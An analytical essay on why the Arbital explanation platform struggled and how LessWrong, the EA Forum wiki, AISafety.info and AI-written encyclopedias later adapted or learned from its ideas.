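One of the first builders of the Czech Wikipedia community, whom another commenter addressed as Jan, read the postmortem and saw an almost complete lack of "community design". Jan had followed several attempts to compete with Wikipedia, including Google's Knol, and had expected all of them to fail. Jan argued that a dedicated community wrote Wikipedia, with hierarchies, social rewards and the possibility of gaining power, and called the idea that a random crowd of visitors wrote it "complete nonsense". Much of Jan's early work on the Czech version was translating documents about norms and setting up processes such as dispute resolution. Jan wrote that most editors want to help collect human knowledge, but that feedback, seeing others improve their edits, and even some kinds of conflict keep them going from day to day.

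Andreev agreed with the criticism overall, but answered that Eric Bruylant, who had experience with the Wikipedia community, had done this work part time, running the Slack channel and writing guidelines. Andreev also thought Wikipedia had an easier task, because its pages didn't have to teach. Another commenter observed that people join in on Wikipedia when they see something wrong. An expert is less likely to step in when a page is correct but confusing, and may not even notice the confusion.

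When someone remarked that Arbital didn't seem to have a good plan for incentives, Yudkowsky replied, "I designed a solution from the start, I'm not stupid," and said the team hadn't implemented it in time. Commenters asked what the solution was, but he didn't describe it in the discussion, so outsiders can't judge whether it would have worked. One of them also pointed out that Arbital had enough time to change direction, and therefore to build something else.

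The order of the plan may matter more than the missing details. Explanations came first, and the systems for rating pages and users came last. If the incentives depended on ratings and karma, Arbital had the least to offer volunteers when it most needed them. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore a fair defense of the full design, but also a criticism of the order in which the team was building it.

### Waiting for Yudkowsky

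Andreev and Yudkowsky disagreed from the first year about how to tell whether they were building the right thing. Andreev wanted to release something small and learn from its users. Yudkowsky thought that users could not give meaningful feedback until they saw the product, and that he could tell when the team was building it correctly. He was also the only person seriously using it, so its designer was its main tester.

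After the team grew, it relied completely on Yudkowsky to decide which features to build and how. He often overruled the others, always with a decent reason. They couldn't predict what he would want next, so they had to wait for him, and he wasn't in the office every day. Late in 2015 he had written a 55-page description of Arbital, but Andreev thought that specifying just the parts they had built would take about 200 pages, and that those parts were perhaps 15% of the vision. Habryka had the impression that even after several long conversations with Yudkowsky, people would still quickly propose things Yudkowsky considered very bad ideas.

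This hurt requisites more than most features. Andreev recalled that Yudkowsky was consistently dissatisfied with what the team implemented and that edge cases accumulated. He thought they should have accepted the feature as good enough and looked for more users. More pages and authors would have settled many of the team's internal arguments. With about 30 pages, the team could adjust the system until those pages worked together, but would learn little about whether the next 300 would.

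The bottleneck doesn't explain all of Arbital's problems, because the team's pace dropped again after it stopped taking Yudkowsky's direction, when three people had to agree. Andreev thought it might have been better to carry on until Yudkowsky considered the product ready.

### Did the format help anyone learn?

Many people read the guide to Bayes' rule and loved it, but Andreev couldn't tell whether they were responding to the format or to Yudkowsky's writing. One reader, who had given up on understanding Bayes' rule, commented on the postmortem that the guide had taught them and their daughter to use it. This is good evidence that people could learn from the guide, but not that the choice of paths helped, because a single page by the same author might have worked as well.

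The team's data couldn't show whether the design worked either. The team tracked how many readers stayed, but people may stay because the prose is entertaining. Andreev wondered how to tell readers that they could have had a much worse experience but didn't. Whether that was true was the more important question, and an experiment could have answered it. The team could have randomly sent half the readers to the path that matched their answers and half to one fixed page, with Yudkowsky writing both, and then given everyone the same new problem to solve.

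Arbital probably had enough readers for this test. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, at the 5% significance level, requires about 350 people. If one in ten of 50 daily readers had finished the problem, the team would have had enough data in ten weeks. One commenter thought the team could have hand-coded the reading side of Arbital in a week, as static pages with no editor or user accounts, and tried that before writing the full software.

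Another commenter concluded that people had found Arbital hard to build and hadn't really tried it. That is true of the whole vision, most of which nobody built, but it is a less convincing excuse for the missing evidence on explanations, since requisites, lenses and a working guide all existed in 2016. When the team dropped mathematical explanations, Andreev wrote in the status post that they still had many ideas to try, and that he would be fairly optimistic about someone else's explanation platform if it had a good strategy for getting writers.

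### Evidence that different readers need different explanations

Education researchers have tested something close to Arbital's premise in their work on the expertise reversal effect, in which support that helps beginners can hold back people who already know the subject. The usual explanation is that beginners have to keep many new things in mind at once, so they benefit when a teacher organizes the material. More advanced students have already organized it, so working through the support takes effort without helping them.

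A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 60 studies, with 176 measured effects and almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, students with little prior knowledge learned more from teaching with a lot of support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while students with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with little support, by 0.428. If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner who gets a lot of support does better than about 69% of beginners who get little, and the average advanced student who gets little support does better than about 67% of advanced students who get a lot.

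These effects are medium-sized and in opposite directions, as Arbital's design required. If extra explanation helped beginners without harming anyone else, one long page could serve everybody.

The research closest to Arbital is on written text. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* describes studies in which readers who knew too little about a subject understood it more deeply from a more elaborated text, while readers who knew enough did better with a less elaborated one. It also cites a study by Leung, Low and Sweller, in which adding a long verbal explanation to an equation didn't help advanced students, who could understand the equation without it. Arbital's short technical lenses were for readers like these students.

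The findings are mixed. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites one study in which worked examples helped students with more prior knowledge learn mathematical argumentation, and another in which they worked better for students with less. Rey and Fischer (2013), in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, noted that nobody had yet tested the effect by giving some participants the expertise during the experiment. When researchers only compare people who already differ in knowledge, the groups may also differ in other ways, such as interest in the subject.

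This research is hard to apply to Arbital for other reasons too. The effect was strongest in higher education, which is encouraging for a site aimed largely at adults, but it was weaker in languages and the humanities, and much writing on alignment is closer to philosophy than to algebra. Too much explanation also probably does less harm on a website, where an expert can skip a paragraph, than in a study, where students usually have to work through the material they are given.

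Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* ties the effect to a learner's knowledge of the particular domain. This favors Arbital's requisites for single subjects over its scale from Math 0 to Math 3.

Even with the right categories, someone has to decide which one each reader belongs in. Learning and the Brain points out that no exact line separates low from high prior knowledge, and advises teachers to start a unit with questions that show what their students know. Arbital asked readers to judge their own level. Since explanations that are too basic or too advanced both do harm, a reader who picks the wrong path could end up worse off than with a single page written for intermediate readers.

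## What have later projects taken from Arbital?

After Arbital closed, Andreev advised people who liked the idea to start their own projects, which could borrow features and general direction from Arbital. LessWrong has borrowed the most, but it left out the software that determined what each reader should read next. Elsewhere, people mostly mention Arbital as a warning.

### LessWrong's import

By early 2025, nobody could register or log in on Arbital's site, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. The LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move the public pages into LessWrong's own wiki. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, people can use some of Arbital's features on any new wiki page, including lenses, likes, claims and custom summaries. When a reader hovers over a link to a page with several summaries, they appear as titled tabs. The imported pages keep paths, guides, subject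 prerequisites and page speeds in a limited, read-only form, but nobody can add these features to new pages.

Roughly speaking, LessWrong kept the features that let readers choose what to read and froze those that selected pages for them. This was probably sensible, because a tab is useful as soon as someone writes a second version of a page, while a path needs many pages with declared requirements and a record of what each reader knows. For example, readers of Arbital's guide to logical decision theory were once asked about their background, but on LessWrong they are now told to pick whichever introduction they prefer.

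The team also gave the alignment pages a reading order, which they had lacked. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* lists 38 entries in two tiers, with the less accessible pages in the second. The team put its favorite pages first, as long as someone reading from the top would not miss a major prerequisite. It also paid test readers to review its choices. Unlike an Arbital path, the list is the same for every reader.

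In the discussion of the import, a commenter said they had found one of Yudkowsky's older essays completely obvious and another very unobvious, and asked for a way to tell in advance which would be which. Arbital had designed requisites to meet this kind of need.

### A new purpose for lenses

Arbital meant lenses mainly for readers with different backgrounds, but when someone on LessWrong asked what lenses were for, the reply focused on authors. Every wiki has to decide which edits to accept. An expert who could write a much better page has little reason to try, because the previous author is attached to the old version and will probably argue for restoring it. Lenses let the expert write a new version and leave the old one alone. If readers prefer the new version, it can eventually replace the original. The reply added that wiki pages often feel written by committee, and that lenses leave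 more room for individual authors.

Arbital had allowed replacements of this kind too, but not lenses written to argue for an opposing view. LessWrong's announcement calls lenses "opinionated tabs". If authors take that literally, a reader who sees two tabs won't know whether the second offers an easier explanation or an opposing view.

The new purpose fits what Habryka wanted in 2024, when he was already considering the import. He hoped it would encourage people to write more pages and keep them up to date, as Gwern does on a personal site. Gwern's *Proposal* suggested a shared entry that anyone could edit, followed by individual entries that only their authors could edit. Good material from the individual entries could move into the shared one. This would have kept one agreed text at the top of each page, whereas LessWrong's lenses can compete for that place.

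LessWrong's index of concepts ranks each page by the score of its most-liked version, so a page that scores 30 but has a lens that scores 50 appears above a page whose best version scores 40. A like counts as much as the reader's strong vote, which is larger for users with more karma, but it gives the author no karma. Likes replaced an earlier system of votes on individual edits, which the team said "didn't quite work out".

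A page's tabs seem to be ordered from most to least liked, except that the main version comes first, so a more popular lens doesn't automatically replace the main version. On alexei and Yudkowsky's *More about Arbital*, the main tab has a score of 4 and comes before a tab about Wikipedia with a score of 12. The other tabs have scores of 4, 3, 3 and 2.

Likes are a poor way to compare versions written for different readers, though they are reasonable for choosing between two versions for the same readers. An introduction for people who dread mathematics could help all of them and still rank last on a site where most readers are comfortable with formulas. Newcomers, who would benefit most from an easy lens, also have the least karma, so their likes count least. At the time of the import, much of the ranking came from two people, Ben Pace and a colleague, who had gone through the pages and liked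 the ones they thought deserved attention.

Several commenters objected to the word "lens", and their objections show that the two purposes had become mixed up. One proposed "variant" or "alternative". Another assumed that a lens was one person's opinionated view of a topic, and suggested "perspective". A third disagreed, saying that lenses were versions for different readers, such as machine learning programmers, professors of decision theory and ordinary people. Someone then pointed out that the third commenter had naturally used the word "version", which might be the better name. Another commenter thought "lens" suggested a view that software generates from the same underlying data, whereas each lens is a separate text that somebody has to write.

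There seems to be no published count of lenses written since the import, so it is hard to tell whether the new purpose has attracted authors. The feature was easy to miss at first. One commenter had to ask what to click on and was told to open the three-dot menu.

Independent mirrors had kept Arbital's text readable for years before the import, and one commenter called the GreaterWrong copy a really good resource for linking to. But that copy lost the control for choosing a lens and the probability votes on claims, so it preserves the text better than it preserves the way readers were supposed to use it.

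### The Effective Altruism Forum wiki

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its main forum started a wiki for much the same reason as Arbital. According to *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum*, people who wanted a simple definition often had to find a specific blog post from 2012 or ask someone. Pablo Stafforini wrote the first articles with a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund. Many also serve as tags, so readers can come across an article while browsing posts on its subject.

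The EA Wiki's funders cited Arbital as a warning. *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki* (Sempere, 2021) quotes the grant rationale, which Max Daniel wrote in May 2021. Daniel's main reservation was that most similar projects seem to fail, because few people read them, the content is poor or the editors leave after a couple of months. He named Arbital as one of four examples, but said some of them might be "ambiguous successes".

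Daniel still recommended the grant. He hoped the wiki would help newcomers learn about the movement and researchers find existing work, and that students and professionals would write for it in their spare time. The wiki gave newcomers and researchers the same articles, which were usually very short. When Sempere surveyed its users, one asked for a feature that Arbital had built years earlier, which let authors link a term so that readers who hovered over it would see a definition of a sentence or two.

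Volunteers contributed little. By September 2021 the wiki had about 115,000 words, of which Stafforini had written 65,000 and volunteers 18,000. The remaining 32,000 came from an older project. In Sempere's table of participants, Stafforini had made 2,142 edits, Michael Aird 734, and the next most active person 49. A festival to attract editors mostly failed to keep them writing articles after it ended. Sempere noted that less experienced people could get similar benefits from writing comments and posts on the forum. If so, attaching a wiki to a busy forum brings it readers but also gives potential writers another way to get those benefits.

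Readers spent roughly 1,000 to 1,800 hours on the wiki in a year, depending on the measure, about as long as Stafforini spent working on it. Sempere thought this was probably a poor use of Stafforini's time if the readers were mostly junior, though a short visit can save someone a long search. Neither of Daniel's two main hopes had largely come true, but Sempere concluded the wiki was probably worth funding because a project like this might need several years to succeed.

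The evaluation also suggests how much writing Arbital could have bought. The grants came to $51,200, or 79 cents for each word that Stafforini published. At that rate, Arbital's $300,000 would have paid for about 380,000 words, well over Yudkowsky's total on the site. The real number would have been lower, because good explanations are harder to write than short encyclopedia entries, but Arbital could clearly have bought a lot of text. Paying writers might not have created a community, though. Stafforini had expected that letting readers vote on edits would increase engagement, and was somewhat surprised to see no sign that it did.

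### AISafety.info

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started AISafety.info, also called Stampy, as an interactive list of questions and answers about existential risk from AI. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* describes an aim close to Arbital's, a single resource for all audiences, but does not mention Arbital. The clearest connection is plex, who lists AISafety.info among several self-funded projects and later advised LessWrong on its import of Arbital. plex told the LessWrong team that editors would need an easy-to-find feed of recent changes, because it would be their home on the site and where they could encourage one another. Jan, the early Czech Wikipedia editor, had made a similar criticism of Arbital.

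AISafety.info mostly accommodates readers at different levels by letting them choose a question. Someone new to the subject can ask for the basics, a skeptic can look up an objection, and someone already convinced can ask how to help. This should suit writers like Yuan, who preferred answering one person's question. But the site publishes each answer for everyone who might ask it, so the writer still has to guess how much readers know. Short answers are also easy to reuse but hard to join into a coherent course, a problem Arbital also had.

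The project paid a small team of editors to improve and expand its material during two three-month "distillation fellowships". The site had 280 answers at its soft launch, with hundreds more in draft. Its funding was insecure, however. *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal from Stampy's AI Safety Info, reports that the project usually spent about $12,000 a month and had cut this to $6,000 with a skeleton crew. It had raised $395 of the $40,000 it wanted, and the full amount would have covered a little over three months at the usual rate.

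The site also has a chatbot that can answer questions nobody has written up. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot searches a curated collection of articles and blog posts for relevant passages, has a language model summarize them, and shows the summary with links to the sources. The page warns that the chatbot will sometimes make things up and advises checking the links when in doubt.

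### Pages written by language models

LongtermWiki, a wiki about AI safety priorities for funders, researchers and policymakers, is the most direct link between Arbital and AI-written explanation. Language models write its pages, and its planning documents include an analysis of similar projects. The analysis draws four lessons from Arbital, AISafety.info and the Effective Altruism Forum wiki: paying contributors, keeping the focus narrow, attaching the wiki to an existing platform, and having a single editorial owner.

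Arbital's history supports some of these lessons better than others. The case for paying writers is fairly strong, since Arbital ran short of volunteers and Stafforini's grant produced most of the new text on the forum wiki. LongtermWiki argues for a narrow focus by contrasting AISafety.info with Arbital, but AISafety.info nearly ran out of money despite being narrow. The advice to have a single owner, who helps only if available to make decisions, is the hardest to reconcile with Arbital's history. Its team was slow both with Yudkowsky in charge and without him.

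A basic page on LongtermWiki costs about $3 to $6 to add, and a better one perhaps $10 to $30. At those prices, Arbital could have afforded every lens it wanted. Andreev estimated that a good explanation takes ten hours of a person's time, which would cost far more.

The August 2025 LessWrong post *Wikipedia, but written by AIs* proposes a similar approach for an entire encyclopedia, though its main text doesn't mention Arbital. It suggests one version of each article for a twelve-year-old and another for adults, perhaps with separate versions for laypeople and experts. The number of volunteers would no longer limit the encyclopedia's growth, but the supply of reliable sources still would. People could comment on an article, and the AI systems would decide whether to change it.

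A chatbot can fit an explanation to a reader more closely than a fixed set of versions can. A reader can tell it that they know algebra but no probability, and then point to the sentence they didn't understand. The chatbot doesn't need an author to have anticipated this kind of reader, or a questionnaire to sort people before they start. This is close to how Yuan liked to explain things, to one person at a time.

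Someone still has to check what the chatbot writes. In November 2025, Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models have improved a great deal since then, but a page that cost a few dollars to write can still take an expert an hour to check. In LongtermWiki, for example, any percentage or letter grade without a citation may be the model's guess.

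Elon Musk announced Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the language model Grok, about two months after the LessWrong proposal. A writer for Prospect found that its entry about them gave their first book an invented subtitle. They could suggest a correction and give a source, but only Grok could make the change. Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future*, also criticized the site for lacking many of the functions that let people work together on Wikipedia.

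Even so, if Grok accepts a correction to a Grokipedia entry, the next reader benefits. When a chatbot makes a mistake while explaining something to one person, nobody else sees the mistake or benefits from its correction. Two people who want to argue about the explanation also have no common text to cite. This problem was milder with Arbital's conditional passages, because an author could inspect all the alternatives on one page.

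*Wikipedia, but written by AIs* argues that a main reason to have an encyclopedia is that chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear, while a public article at least gives everyone the same answer, even when it is wrong. One commenter doubted that a shared answer would be enough, because a slightly different prompt might have produced an article with different conclusions, and readers would have no way of knowing.

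Another commenter thought language models were bad at writing new articles from scratch and much better at translating an existing one for a particular reader. This suggests combining the two approaches, so that people check and cite one public page and a model rewrites it for whoever asks. Readers of LongtermWiki can already do something like this by having their own chatbot go through the wiki and summarize the parts that interest them.

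The rewritten version can still be wrong, and the readers who need it most are the least able to notice. Someone who asks for a simple account of the orthogonality thesis may read that an AI system of any intelligence could have any goal, when the thesis claims only that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. They could check this against the original page, but they asked for a simpler version because they found that page too hard.
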